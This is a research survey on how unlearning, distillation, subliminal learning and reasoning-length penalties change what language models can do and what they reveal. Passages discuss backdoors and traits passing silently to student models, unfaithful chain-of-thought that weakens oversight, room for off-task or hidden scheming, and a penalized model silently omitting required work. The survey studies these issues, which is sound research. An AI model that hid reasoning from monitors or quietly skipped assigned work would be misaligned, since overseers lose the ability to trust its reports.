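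Developers don't normally have a perfectly ignorant model to copy, so the researchers made substitutes by suppressing the bilingual model's Korean with existing "unlearning" methods. One of these trains the model to spread its predictions evenly over all tokens whenever it sees Korean, while keeping its English the same. Suppression takes labeled examples amounting to less than 0.01% of the original training data, but the model relearns Korean quickly. The researchers then used unlabeled text to distill the suppressed model into a fresh network of the same design. The fresh network also had no visible Korean, but it took much longer to relearn it, in some cases nearly as long as a model trained only on filtered data.

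The result depends on how well unlearning worked on the teacher. In the arithmetic experiment, one unlearning method left the teacher with 62% accuracy on the addition and subtraction it was supposed to keep and 6.8% on multiplication and division. Another method left it with 80% and 1.3%. Students of the first teacher relearned multiplication and division faster than students of the second.

Training a new network from random weights is expensive, so Lee and colleagues looked for something in between. Their method, UNDO, damages the suppressed model and then repairs it by distillation. The damaged weights are

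(1 − α) × (suppressed weights) + αβ × (random noise)

where α sets how much of the old model to erase and β sets the strength of the noise. With α = 0.6, each weight shrinks to 40% of its value before the noise goes in. The damaged model then trains to match the suppressed one until it regains at least 95% of its performance on the wanted skills.

More damage made the unwanted ability harder to relearn but took more compute to repair. For Korean, a damage level of α = 0.2 was enough to help noticeably, while multiplication and division required about 0.55. At its strongest setting, UNDO made the ability as hard to relearn as it was for a model retrained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, using 60% to 80% of the compute that retraining took.

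The method did less well on an existing model. The researchers used it on Google's Gemma-2-2B to remove knowledge that could help someone make biological or cyber weapons. It slowed relearning but lowered the model's MMLU score by almost 5%, and some other methods balanced the two equally well. The researchers suspect they trained the model too little, since the repair used only 0.015% as much text as Gemma's original training.

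Firms already distill models to cut running costs, so suppressing an ability first would be cheap. But cost pressure alone won't lead them to do it, because someone has to decide which ability to suppress. Most cheap student models also don't start from random weights. DeepSeek's started as existing Qwen and Llama models, and Nvidia's headline classifiers started as pruned copies of their teacher.

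Heavy pruning followed by narrow retraining resembles UNDO because both damage the whole network and then restore only some of its abilities. The smallest headline classifier, which scored no better than guessing on general knowledge, may therefore have lost most of that knowledge, but its developers didn't run a relearning test. Michaud and colleagues tried to recover skills after pruning and often succeeded when the skills shared neurons.

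### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A student model can also acquire a trait that its training text never mentions, an effect that Cloud and colleagues named subliminal learning in 2025. In one example, they instructed a language model to love cats and then had it write sequences of random-looking numbers. They discarded anything that wasn't a number and fine-tuned a second model on the rest. When asked for its favorite animal, the second model answered "cat" more often than before. The effect appeared reliably only when both models came from the same base model.

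Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that explains why the shared starting point matters. Suppose teacher and student both start with weights θ₀, and training moves the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ_T. On any given input, this changes the teacher's outputs by about JΔ_T, where J is a table of how much each output responds to each weight. The student now takes one step of gradient descent to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's. Its weights move by

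Δ_S = η Jᵀ J Δ_T

where η is the learning rate. The overlap between the two movements is

Δ_T · Δ_S = η ‖J Δ_T‖²

which can't be negative because it is a square. So the student moves at least partly in the teacher's direction, or at right angles to it, whatever inputs the researchers choose. If the teacher got its trait from a gradient step that lowered some loss, a small enough step by the student won't raise that loss, and will usually lower it.

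A network with two weights shows how this works. Its output on number sequences is w₁ + w₂, and its fondness for cats is w₁. Training the teacher to love cats raises w₁ by 0.1, which also raises its number output by 0.1. The student starts with the same weights as the teacher did and trains only on the teacher's number output. Gradient descent raises both of the student's weights by 0.05 to match, so its fondness for cats rises half as much as the teacher's did. In a student with different starting weights, the parts that produce numbers would have no particular connection to the parts that concern cats.

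The theorem requires the two models to have the same design and the same starting weights, so that J is the same for both. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) explains this in a version of the derivation. The trait must also affect the teacher's outputs on the chosen inputs, or JΔ_T is zero and the trait isn't passed on. The theorem covers only a small first step of training. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that it doesn't guarantee anything about a long training run, especially once the teacher has moved far from the starting point.

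The overlap can last much longer than the proof requires. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) trained a small teacher network to recognize handwritten digits and a student network only to match the teacher's extra outputs, which don't stand for any digit. The student still picked up some of the teacher's ability. The overlap was weak but stayed positive throughout training, and it contributed to what the student learned.

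In language models the effect is more fragile. Most experiments with open models use LoRA, which trains only a small adapter whose rank sets its capacity. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model on numbers generated by a teacher model that favored wolves. The trained model's answers mentioned wolves 50% of the time at rank 32, compared with 9% before training and 10% at rank 512. Training all the weights produced no effect. The trait also depended on context. At rank 32, removing the standard opening instruction used during training cut the figure from 50% to 13%.

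*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) likewise found no transfer in three models when all the weights could change. It also found that an optimizer that rescales each weight's updates produced transfer but plain gradient descent did not, even when the student matched its training data about as well. This counts against the theorem as an explanation, since the theorem describes plain gradient descent. But the theorem only gives the direction in which the student moves, not how far, and in these models the movement may be too small to notice.

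Other work extends the effect from preferences to abilities. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher trained on 50,000 examples to predict the outputs of a small random network, and a student from the same base model gained some of that skill from unrelated data. Backdoors, which are hidden behaviors set off by a trigger, could pass the same way. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a trait can pass even through a judge's scores, when the student trains only on its own writing and the judge's hidden trait affects only the reward.

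### Why the starting weights matter

These findings agree with those of Lee and colleagues once we account for the starting weights. The fresh student had the same design as its teacher but different random weights, so the theorem did not predict that it would move toward the teacher's hidden Korean. It could learn only from the teacher's outputs, and with Korean suppressed, those outputs gave it no way to learn the language. The cat-loving student started from the same base as its teacher, so training it to match the numbers also moved it toward the trait.

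Randomness isn't what protects the fresh student. The digit-recognizing networks also begin with random weights, but teacher and student begin with the same ones.

A hidden ability can therefore reach a student from its own earlier training or through its teacher's outputs. Starting the student from new random weights rules out the first route and makes the second much less likely, though perhaps not impossible. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites a recent finding that traits can pass between unrelated models when the teacher is asked about a wide range of subjects, as it would be in general-purpose distillation. A bias has more chances to show in the text of such varied answers, so this may be closer to ordinary imitation.

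When a firm makes a cheap version of its own general model, it often starts from the same base or from a pruned copy. The new model can then keep hidden abilities from its earlier training or acquire them through signals in the original model's outputs. But these signals are easy to disrupt. According to *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026), shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the text destroys them. For most commercial students, what they learned before distillation is probably the larger source of hidden abilities.

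### Leaving the ability out of training

Developers can also try not to teach an ability. The Chinese company Moonshot tried this with hacking before it released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in 2026. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model's skill at attacking software had grown steadily during training. Moonshot traced this to security material in the general training text and security tasks in its reinforcement learning. It removed both from the later stages of training and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

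Moonshot then tested versions trained with and without this material on recently disclosed flaws in programs such as the Linux kernel. Each version received the source code and a short hint, and had to make the program run code that the model chose. The version trained with the material solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version, trained without it, solved 81% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3%.

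Leaving out the security material Moonshot had identified doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but undid only about a sixth of its improvement over K3. The other 48 percentage points of improvement came from training without that material.

Some of the remaining skill may come from K3. K3.1 Pro is K3 with further training, and the removal affected only the later stages, so that training could build on whatever K3 already knew about security. But K3 solved only a third of the tasks. Most of the gain probably came from general improvement at reading code, finding mistakes and carrying out long plans, which also make up most of an attacker's work.

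Leaving Korean out of the training data works because no amount of English teaches it. A model trained only on English lacks Korean and is slow to learn it. But hacking consists largely of skills that a good programmer already has, so a model with those skills can work out how to hack with little or no direct teaching.

This also limits what a relearning test can show about safety. If a strong coding model that never saw an attack learns to write one almost at once, a model that has "lost" the ability may relearn it no faster than this control and still be dangerous. Cost pressure can't remove such an ability from a coding service, because the ability is made up of skills the customer is paying for.

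## What happens when models are pressed to reason in fewer steps?

Developers can also press a model to reason briefly by penalizing each token it writes before it answers. Long reasoning costs money and keeps the user waiting, because the model writes one token at a time. Each token takes more compute than the last, because the model compares it with all the previous ones. If the reasoning is ten times as long, the model makes about a hundred times as many comparisons. It also has to keep results for every earlier token in memory.

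Arora and Zanette (2025) point out in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently* that these costs could force even a large technology company to run its models at a loss to match a competitor. Some of the spending is wasteful. For example, DeepSeek's distilled seven-billion-parameter model wrote more than a page when asked "How much is 1+1?"

### A price on length

Arora and Zanette train models by reinforcement learning with the reward

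correct × (1 − α × σ(z)), where z = (length − mean length) / (standard deviation of length)

"Correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean and standard deviation come from the model's own correct answers to the same problem. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, so the length penalty never exceeds α.

A correct answer of any length gets a higher reward than a wrong one. But training favors the way of answering with the highest average reward, which can be less accurate. Suppose correct answers to a problem average 4,000 tokens, with a standard deviation of 1,000. A careful approach takes 5,000 tokens and is right 92% of the time, while a brief one takes 3,000 and is right 85%. The table shows their average rewards.

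| α | Careful | Brief |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| 0.1 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| 0.4 | 0.65 | 0.76 |

At α = 0.4, the brief approach would earn more reward even if it were right only 74% of the time. Arora and Zanette prove that an ideal model would lose no accuracy under this reward, because it would give the shortest correct answer to every problem. The proof assumes that the model can learn a correct answer for each problem separately. A real model is often unsure, and then a short answer can earn more reward on average even if it is less likely to be right.

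In the experiments, answers usually became much shorter with little loss of accuracy. With α = 0.1, the DeepSeek model's answers to MATH-500, a set of competition-style problems, shrank from about 4,000 tokens to 2,600, and accuracy fell by about 2 percentage points. With α = 0.2, its answers shrank by 83% on GSM8K, the school math test, but by only 27% on the much harder AIME, where accuracy fell by about 4 points. Training took only 100 steps, so it probably selected among ways of reasoning the model already had.

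Training may not apply a length penalty at the strength the developer set. A common method divides the rewards for each problem by their spread. If every attempt at a problem is correct, the rewards differ only in the length penalty, and dividing by their spread cancels the penalty's weight, α, so a tiny penalty has the same effect as a large one. When Arora and Zanette divided rewards this way, length and accuracy both dropped sharply.

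Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *DLER*, also blame the training recipe for much of the lost accuracy. They used the simplest penalty, which cuts off answers at a fixed length, and improved the rest of the training. This shortened outputs by over 70% and gave better accuracy than earlier shortening methods.

Other developers change the length penalty itself. Mistral used a mild one to signal to its reasoning model that an answer was nearing the maximum length, according to *Magistral* (2025). In *Just Enough Thinking*, Xiang, Blagden and colleagues (2025) penalize each token more heavily on problems the model usually solves. If the model makes eight attempts at each problem, the penalty per token is eight times as large on a problem it always solves as on one it solves once. But *APR* (2026) objects that such penalties still apply to the whole answer, so they penalize necessary and redundant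 steps alike.

### How short is too short?

Some pressure to shorten reasoning can improve accuracy. Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, trained three small models with length penalties of different strengths. In many of their comparisons, accuracy was highest at an intermediate length. One four-billion-parameter model scored 24.7% on AIME when its answers averaged about 6,600 tokens. Trained without a penalty, it averaged over 12,000 tokens and scored 19.5%. Another model did as well without a penalty as with the best penalty, or slightly better.

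When many answers to each problem were sampled, the most common one was right more often as reasoning grew longer, even after the accuracy of individual answers had stopped rising. Longer reasoning improved the model's most common answer but also gave each attempt more chances to diverge from it. Very short reasoning scattered the answers too, because the model had not yet converged on one.

Penalties also change what the model writes. Arora and Zanette counted phrases that signal checking, backtracking or trying another approach in answers to MATH-500. At α = 0.4, checking phrases fell from 4.6 to 1.2 per answer and backtracking phrases from 19.1 to 6.4. Shorter answers tend to contain fewer such phrases, but Luc Feron and a co-author (2026) found in *Side effects of length penalty in RL* that "wait" also became rarer per token during training, because the longest correct answers used it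 at a higher rate than the shortest.

### Learning from a teacher that has the answer

Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, studied a form of training that shortens reasoning without penalizing length. In self-distillation, one model serves as both teacher and student, but only the teacher's prompt includes a correct solution. The student attempts the problem, and training moves its probability for each next token toward the teacher's.

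A model writes much less when its prompt contains the solution. On 100 fairly hard problems, the DeepSeek model averaged 13,054 tokens per answer without the solution and used words such as "wait", "maybe" and "perhaps" about 180 times. With the full solution in the prompt, it averaged 1,873 tokens and used such words about nine times.

Students trained this way wrote shorter answers, expressed less doubt and got worse at math. Performance fell by 45.9% in a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters, 12.1% in the 8-billion-parameter version and 40.7% in the DeepSeek model. These appear to be relative falls in accuracy on AIME 2024, averaged over 16 attempts per problem. If so, the DeepSeek model's accuracy would have fallen from about 55% to about 32%.

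The training data did not include the AIME problems, so these drops are out-of-distribution results. On AMC 2023, an easier competition, the DeepSeek model's score fell by about 15%. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the same training problems slightly raised its scores on both tests.

A simpler experiment rules out wrong answers in the training data as the cause. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned the DeepSeek model on 800 correct solutions it wrote unaided, and separately on 800 correct solutions it wrote with the solution in its prompt. The table shows accuracy in percent.

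| | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 54.8 | 37.9 | 89.1 | 92.2 |
| Unaided solutions | 51.0 | 40.0 | 87.7 | 90.9 |
| Solutions written with help | 20.2 | 12.7 | 57.0 | 65.5 |

When a model is given the answer to a problem, the solution it writes goes straight to that answer. A model that imitates such solutions writes as confidently, but without the information that justified the confidence.

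In one example, an AIME problem asks for the number of ways to fill a grid of two rows and three columns with digits so that two sums equal given values. The self-distilled model found that the two digits in each column must add up to 9, which leaves ten choices per column, and answered 1,000. It left out the requirement that the digits in the top row add up to 8. Testing a single grid with 9s on top and 0s below would have exposed the mistake. A model trained by ordinary reinforcement learning kept rechecking its work and found the correct answer, 45.

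Kim and colleagues also tested whether removing words that express doubt lowers accuracy. During ordinary reinforcement learning, they penalized ten such words, even in correct answers. Accuracy fell, though less than under self-distillation. This is good evidence that expressing doubt matters, but the penalty also shortened the answers, so the test doesn't fully separate the effect of less doubt from that of shorter reasoning.

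Self-distillation works well on narrow tasks. Earlier researchers found that it made models' chemistry answers shorter and more accurate when the training and test questions came from the same six types. When Kim and colleagues trained models on 128 math problems or fewer, the models quickly reached high training scores with answers up to eight times shorter. At 512 problems, further shortening began to lower even the training score. The models trained on the fewest problems did worst on unfamiliar ones.

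This is close to what Drexler predicts. Doubt is unnecessary when a model handles only a few familiar types of problem, and training that favors direct answers removes it. The resulting model is faster at its own task and worse at others, but it also loses the tendency to detect its own mistakes.

### Cutting repetition

Other ways of shortening reasoning do much less harm. In *Learning from Partial Chain-of-Thought via Truncated-Reasoning Self-Distillation*, Silvestri and Cetin (2026) had a frozen copy of a model reason in full and answer. They then cut that reasoning off at a random point and trained the model to give the same answer from what was left, without training it on the reasoning itself.

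Training a Qwen3 model with four billion parameters this way on GSM8K problems raised its MATH-500 score from 45.4% to 58.8% when its reasoning was limited to 512 tokens. With up to 8,192 tokens, its score fell from 91.4% to 86.2%. Its correct answers to MATH-500 shrank from 2,810 tokens to 1,216. The model lost 2 points on a number puzzle called Countdown and gained 5 on a harder set of math problems called Dolci.

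A second model, Phi-4-mini-reasoning, kept or improved its full-length accuracy on all three new benchmarks. Its score on MATH-500 rose from 56% to 88% although its correct answers there got no shorter, so training must have fixed something other than wasted steps. The researchers chose which version of each model to report partly by its scores on these benchmarks, so the results look somewhat better than they would on a fresh test.

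Training on hard problems was riskier. When Silvestri and Cetin trained the Qwen model on Dolci itself, where its correct answers had averaged almost 7,000 tokens, its accuracy on Dolci with full-length reasoning fell from 34% to 24%. A model can't learn to reach a conclusion from partial reasoning if the missing part contains most of the steps it needs.

In Jiang, Li and Ferraro's *DRP* (2025), a teacher model, GPT-4o, edits a student model's own reasoning. It divides the reasoning into steps that each use one skill, such as adding or applying a formula, then keeps, deletes, shortens or merges each step. The student, a DeepSeek model, trains on the result. Its answers to GSM8K problems fell from 917 tokens to 328, while accuracy rose from 91.7% to 94.1%. On three benchmarks outside the training data, its reasoning shrank by 28% to 43% with no loss of accuracy.

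Training the same student on GPT-4o's own short solutions worked less well. Its score on MATH-500 fell from 92.4% to 88.6%, compared with 93.0% after training on its edited reasoning. It also solved 13 of 30 AIME problems instead of 15, and 28 of 40 AMC problems instead of 31. The AIME and AMC tests are too small for these differences to mean much on their own, but the student did worse on all three tests. According to Jiang and colleagues, the teacher's short solutions often leave out steps that the student needs.

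Shortening a model's reasoning can be harmless even when it removes doubt as well as repetition. Silvestri and Cetin give an example in which a boy keeps 5 of 25 lollipops and divides the rest among four friends. The original model gets the answer, repeats the subtraction and division, and checks whether it missed anything. The trained model does each calculation once. Losing the checking and doubt did no harm here because the first attempt at such an easy problem is almost always right.

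Checking an answer justifies the extra tokens when the first attempt is likely to be wrong, which is more common on unfamiliar problems. The successful methods left the model with reasoning it could produce without knowing the answer, while the harmful ones taught it to write as if it already knew. The studies also differ in other ways, including how strongly the models were trained. Jiang and colleagues changed only a small adapter, while Kim and colleagues changed all the weights. In Kim and colleagues' study, lowering the learning rate delayed the damage but did not prevent it.

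### Losses that accuracy tests miss

Shortening a model's reasoning can also weaken behavior that math tests don't measure. *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared models whose reasoning had been shortened with their originals on safety, on admitting when a passage doesn't contain the answer, and on questions in 29 languages. L1, a method that trains models to meet length targets, lowered an eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's rate of safe responses to harmful requests from 69% to 59%, but raised its multilingual score by 2 points. In a model with 1.5 billion parameters, L1 hardly changed safety, but the share of unanswerable questions that the model recognized fell from 51% to 35%.

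The losses varied so much between methods that length alone can't explain them. Zeng and colleagues' method, which took safety into account during training, shortened reasoning by 19% with much smaller losses. As with the models Guha and colleagues distilled, a safeguard can weaken when training leaves it out, even while reasoning stays strong.

### Does the reasoning disappear or become silent?

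*Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (2025) reports cases in which reasoning shrank by 90% and the answer was still right. A correct answer doesn't show whether the model skipped the missing steps or did them without writing them out.

A network's fixed depth limits how much reasoning a model can do without writing it out. The model can do some of the unwritten steps in layers it had been using poorly, but it can't fit a long chain of dependent steps into one forward pass.

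The shortest limits in Silvestri and Cetin's experiments come closest to directly testing whether models learn to reason without writing the steps down. With 32 tokens of reasoning, too few to solve most problems in writing, training raised the Qwen model's GSM8K score only from 19% to 23%. With 128 tokens, enough for a brief solution, it raised the score from 26% to 64%. Most of the gain on GSM8K therefore seems to come from more compact writing. On Countdown, however, the score with 32 tokens rose from 12% to 27%, which suggests that some of the search was no longer written out. The models could also write up to 200 tokens in the answer, so some of the reasoning may have moved there.

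Kim and colleagues examined whether the model had become less uncertain or had only stopped expressing its uncertainty. They measured entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. Entropy fell from 0.38 to 0.25 in the self-distilled DeepSeek model and rose slightly under ordinary reinforcement learning. This suggests that the self-distilled model did become less uncertain. But entropy measures uncertainty about the next token, and it can be low even when the model's answer is uncertain.

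Shortening the reasoning also raises the question of whether the remaining text is faithful, meaning that it accurately represents how the model reached its answer. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) tests this by cutting the reasoning short and checking whether the answer changes. If it doesn't, the model may have reached its answer before writing the part that was cut. Silvestri and Cetin train models to give the same answer when their reasoning is cut short, so their method could make any late reasoning that remains less informative about how the model reached its answer.

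Studies have found different effects of length penalties on faithfulness. Arora and Zanette added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favors a certain answer. When the model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. The reasoning mentioned it 62% of the time before training with a length penalty and between 48% and 58% afterward, depending on the penalty. A model without reasoning training mentioned the hint 30% of the time.

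Feron and a co-author reached the opposite conclusion, partly by testing the same models. Arora and Zanette had searched for words such as "professor", whereas Feron and the co-author asked a language model to judge whether the reasoning relied on the hint. A model that mentions the professor, says it will think independently and then picks the professor's answer anyway would pass the word search but not the language model's check. By the second measure, faithfulness rose as the penalty grew stronger, both in Arora and Zanette's models and in two that Feron and the co-author trained.

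The second measure is better because a model can mention a hint without admitting that it used it. But nobody has explained the increase. Shorter answers tended to be more faithful even before training, yet this accounts for less than half of the increase in the Qwen model examined. Moving the hint within the prompt also changed scores considerably. All the models had eight billion parameters or fewer, so larger ones may behave differently.

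The same study found decisions that did not appear in the written reasoning. In one test, a model had to move a piece of code and return the whole file. After training with a length penalty, it often made the change correctly but left out the rest of the file. A language model that read its reasoning could not predict the omission. When the researchers rearranged the file so that a later part also needed editing, the model included that part. It was skipping work that didn't affect the substance of the task.

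OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* lists length penalties as one reason to expect that models' written reasoning will become less useful for overseeing them. This is a forecast, and the evidence from small models is mixed so far.

### Room for off-task thought

These results give limited support to the hope that pressure to reason briefly will stop a model from thinking about anything but its task. A length penalty does discourage long written digressions. But Arora and Zanette's reward compares each answer's length only with that of other correct answers to the same problem. If all of them contained the same 500-token digression, the average length would rise by 500 tokens and the digression would not lower the reward. Training can remove the digression only if some attempts leave it out. Xiang and colleagues' penalty is also smallest on hard problems, so a model has the most room to digress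 there.

A model trained to reason in fewer steps can often still use more when told to. Feron and a co-author gave a model a long text and asked it to count the spelling mistakes. Before training, it went through the text word by word and was right 94% of the time. After training with a length penalty, it sometimes judged whole paragraphs at once, and its accuracy fell to 84%. When they told it to think step by step, it went back to checking each word, so the penalty had changed its default behavior without removing the ability.

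A penalty on written reasoning steps doesn't affect off-task reasoning that a model does without writing it down, such as the few steps in Carlsmith's estimate. The penalty does discourage written plotting, but it also removes much of the checking that a careful model does on its assigned task.

Developers could instead limit the computation in each forward pass and let the model write as much as it needs. *Architectures for Increased Externalisation of Reasoning* argues that small, shallow models would have to write out more of their reasoning, which would reduce their capacity for hidden scheming. A length penalty works against this by discouraging the model from writing out its reasoning.

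## Do running costs lead firms to specialists or to cheap generalists?

A firm will prune, distill or retrain a model only if doing so saves more than it costs. Cost pressure makes AI services narrower only if that saving comes from removing abilities the task does not need. But a firm can also cut costs by switching to a smaller general model or by running the same model more efficiently, and neither has to make the system narrower.

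### What a smaller model saves

Developers estimate how much compute a model needs with two rules of thumb, which *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) also uses. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND arithmetic operations. Running it takes about 2N operations per token, one multiplication and one addition for each parameter. Training takes three times as many per token because it also involves calculating how to change each parameter. By these estimates, running a model has used more compute than training it once the model has processed more than three times as many tokens as it trained on.

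Suppose a firm uses a general model with 70 billion parameters and considers replacing it with one that has 8 billion. Each token would then take 16 billion operations instead of 140 billion, a saving of 124 billion. The table shows how many tokens, read or written, the small model must process before the total saving equals the compute used to train it.

| How the firm gets the small model | Training operations | Tokens to break even | Time at a billion tokens a day |
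|---|---|---|---|
| Trains it from scratch on 15 trillion tokens | 7.2 × 10²³ | 5.8 trillion | 16 years |
| Prunes the large model, then trains on 100 billion tokens | 4.8 × 10²¹ | 39 billion | 39 days |
| Fine-tunes an existing small model on 100 million tokens | 4.8 × 10¹⁸ | 39 million | about an hour |

If the firm uses the large model as a teacher during recovery training, it also has to run that model on the 100 billion tokens. This raises the break-even point for pruning to about 150 billion tokens.

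The model trained from scratch would probably not be a specialist, because hardly any narrow task has 15 trillion tokens of text. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024) recommends this kind of model for heavy general use. The Chinchilla rule, which gives the best model for a fixed training budget, is about 20 training tokens per parameter. According to the paper, a developer who expects around a billion requests should train a much smaller model for much longer, on up to thousands of tokens per parameter. The small model in the table gets 1,875. In this case, running costs affect the model's size and training time, but give the developer no reason to narrow its subject matter.

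Fine-tuning an existing small model is by far the cheapest option, and it probably removes the fewest abilities. Jain and colleagues found that fine-tuning often adds a thin wrapper around abilities that stay intact. A firm that considers only compute costs would therefore choose the method least likely to make its service lean in Drexler's sense.

The example leaves out most of the cost of a specialist: collecting the data, running failed experiments, testing the result and keeping it working. The smaller model may also make more mistakes. Suppose it saves 50 cents per million tokens and each request uses 1,000 tokens. The firm then saves 50 cents per thousand requests, and one extra mistake in those thousand cancels the saving if it costs more than 50 cents to fix.

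Counting operations also misses some advantages of small models. *Scaling Inference-Efficient Language Models* (2025) argues that estimates should include memory and delay. At 16 bits per weight, a model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 gigabytes, which is more than many single chips can hold, while one with 8 billion takes up 16 gigabytes. A chip usually has to read all the weights from memory for each new token, so the smaller model answers faster.

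### When a specialist pays

A specialist is most attractive when a firm repeats a task many times, needs quick answers, or has to run the model on a phone or laptop. In *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), researchers at Nvidia argue that much of the work inside AI agents fits this description. An agent may call a language model hundreds of times to pick a tool, fill in a form or summarize a document. Its developers write long prompts to confine a general model to a few of its skills, so the researchers argue that a small model fine-tuned on those prompts would be enough. They estimate that a model with 7 billion parameters is 10 to 30 times cheaper to serve than one with 70 billion to 175 billion, which is roughly what the 2N rule implies.

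They propose that a firm log its agent's calls to a large model, remove private data, group the calls into recurring tasks and fine-tune a small model for each task. They consider 10,000 to 100,000 examples enough. At 1,000 tokens each, 100,000 examples come to the 100 million tokens in the table. They would keep the large model for open-ended conversation and hard reasoning. *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025), a survey, similarly recommends small models by default, with large ones as a fallback.

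Nvidia has a commercial interest in this argument. Its researchers cite the company's own small models, Nemotron-H and Hymba, as evidence, and its serving software, Dynamo, as a reason to expect the obstacles to adopting small models to shrink. But Nvidia also sells the chips that run large models, so it benefits when firms use those too. The researchers admit that newer agents have mostly kept using general models, which they attribute to investment in central data centers, general-purpose benchmarks and a lack of publicity for small models.

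*Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Lean Language Models* (Chan, Nanni and colleagues, 2025) describes one such specialist, a medical system from the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI. It answers questions using the National Health Service's web pages on nearly a thousand medical conditions. A patient describes their symptoms, and the system looks up the five most relevant pages. A language model then reasons from these pages to name the likely condition and suggest a next step, such as self-care or a visit to the emergency department.

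The researchers fine-tuned general Qwen models on 2,000 invented queries, with reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1. The table shows accuracy on 1,000 other invented queries. The right page was among the five pages only 76% of the time, so the condition score could not exceed that.

| Model, with five pages to read | Memory | Condition | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, 1.5 billion parameters | 3 GB | 53% | 47% |
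| Fine-tuned, 3 billion | 6 GB | 56% | 48% |
| Fine-tuned, 32 billion | 64 GB | 56% | 51% |
| Original Qwen, 32 billion | 64 GB | 54% | 50% |
| DeepSeek-R1, 671 billion | 1,342 GB | 56% | 51% |

A model that fits on a laptop nearly matched its teacher, which needs over 200 times as much memory. Fine-tuning barely improved the 32-billion-parameter model but helped the smallest ones a lot, because they interpreted the pages poorly without it.

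This success is better evidence for small models than for narrow ones. By "lean", Chan and colleagues mean small, and nothing in their method removes abilities Qwen already had. They mainly wanted privacy, since hospitals and government departments often can't send sensitive questions to an outside company. The project also shows how much computing the break-even example omits, since fine-tuning the largest model took only about 80 of the roughly 3,700 hours of chip time the whole project used.

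### One model for many customers

The Nvidia researchers take seriously the objection that central general models may still be cheaper to run. A chip can process requests from many users together, reading the weights from memory once for all of them. A general model with thousands of customers nearly always has requests waiting, but a specialist model with one customer may sit idle at night and run short of capacity at noon.

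Idle time can cancel the cost advantage of a small model. Suppose a specialist with 8 billion parameters keeps its chips busy 10% of the time, while a shared model with 70 billion does so 90% of the time. If firms pay for idle chips in both cases, the costs per token are in the ratio of 8/0.1 to 70/0.9, or about 80 to 78. The specialist costs slightly more even though it does about a ninth of the arithmetic per token. A firm that runs its own specialist also has to hire people to maintain it. The Nvidia researchers say that which option is cheaper depends heavily on the case, and that "the jury is still out".

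Adapters let a firm specialize a model and still share it. In LoRA, the most common kind, the developer freezes a matrix of weights W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, so that the layer uses

W + BA

If W has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, B has 4,000 rows and r columns, and A has r rows and 4,000 columns. With r = 16, the developer trains 128,000 numbers, 0.8% of the 16 million in W. According to the Nvidia researchers, training a small model this way takes only a few hours of chip time.

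One server can then hold a single copy of W and a separate adapter for each task. It runs requests for all tasks through the shared weights together and adds the correction from the matching adapter to each. At 16 bits per weight, a hundred separate models with 8 billion parameters each would take up 1,600 gigabytes, while one such model with a hundred adapters of this relative size would take up about 29 gigabytes.

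This saving makes it harder to strip abilities from the model, because the shared weights have to serve every task. The firm can't delete an ability that one customer never uses if another depends on it. For the vendor, the task is everything its customers ask for, so little of the model is surplus. An adapter can change how the model behaves for one customer, but switching it off brings back the original general model.

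Unpredictable requests also favor general models, though a firm can handle some of them by trying a small model first and passing its failures to a large one. With the two sizes in the earlier example, this saves compute as long as fewer than about 89% of requests need the large model. But failures can be hard to recognize, because a specialist that answers an unfamiliar question confidently and wrongly never causes the request to be passed on.

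### Small general models keep improving

A firm that builds a specialist has to compare it with the general models that will be on sale a few months later. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, measured how quickly small models have been catching up. They define a model's capability density as

(parameters that a reference model would need for the same score) / (parameters the model actually has)

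A 4-billion-parameter model that scores as well as a 12-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 3. Among 29 open models, the highest density doubled about every 3.3 months. MiniCPM, a 2.4-billion-parameter model released in February 2024, roughly matched a 7-billion-parameter model released four months earlier.

At that rate, the size needed for a given score would fall from 70 billion parameters to 8 billion in about ten months. By then, a firm that had trained its own small model from scratch to save on running costs, and used it for a billion tokens a day, would still be 15 years from breaking even. The trend is based on open models released by late 2024, and part of it may reflect training on material that resembles the tests.

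The five tests covered broad knowledge, reasoning, math and coding, so the smaller models were still generalists. Xiao and colleagues found that pruning and distillation usually produced models with lower density than the originals. A firm that wants a cheaper model may therefore do better to wait for a new small generalist than to compress an old large one.

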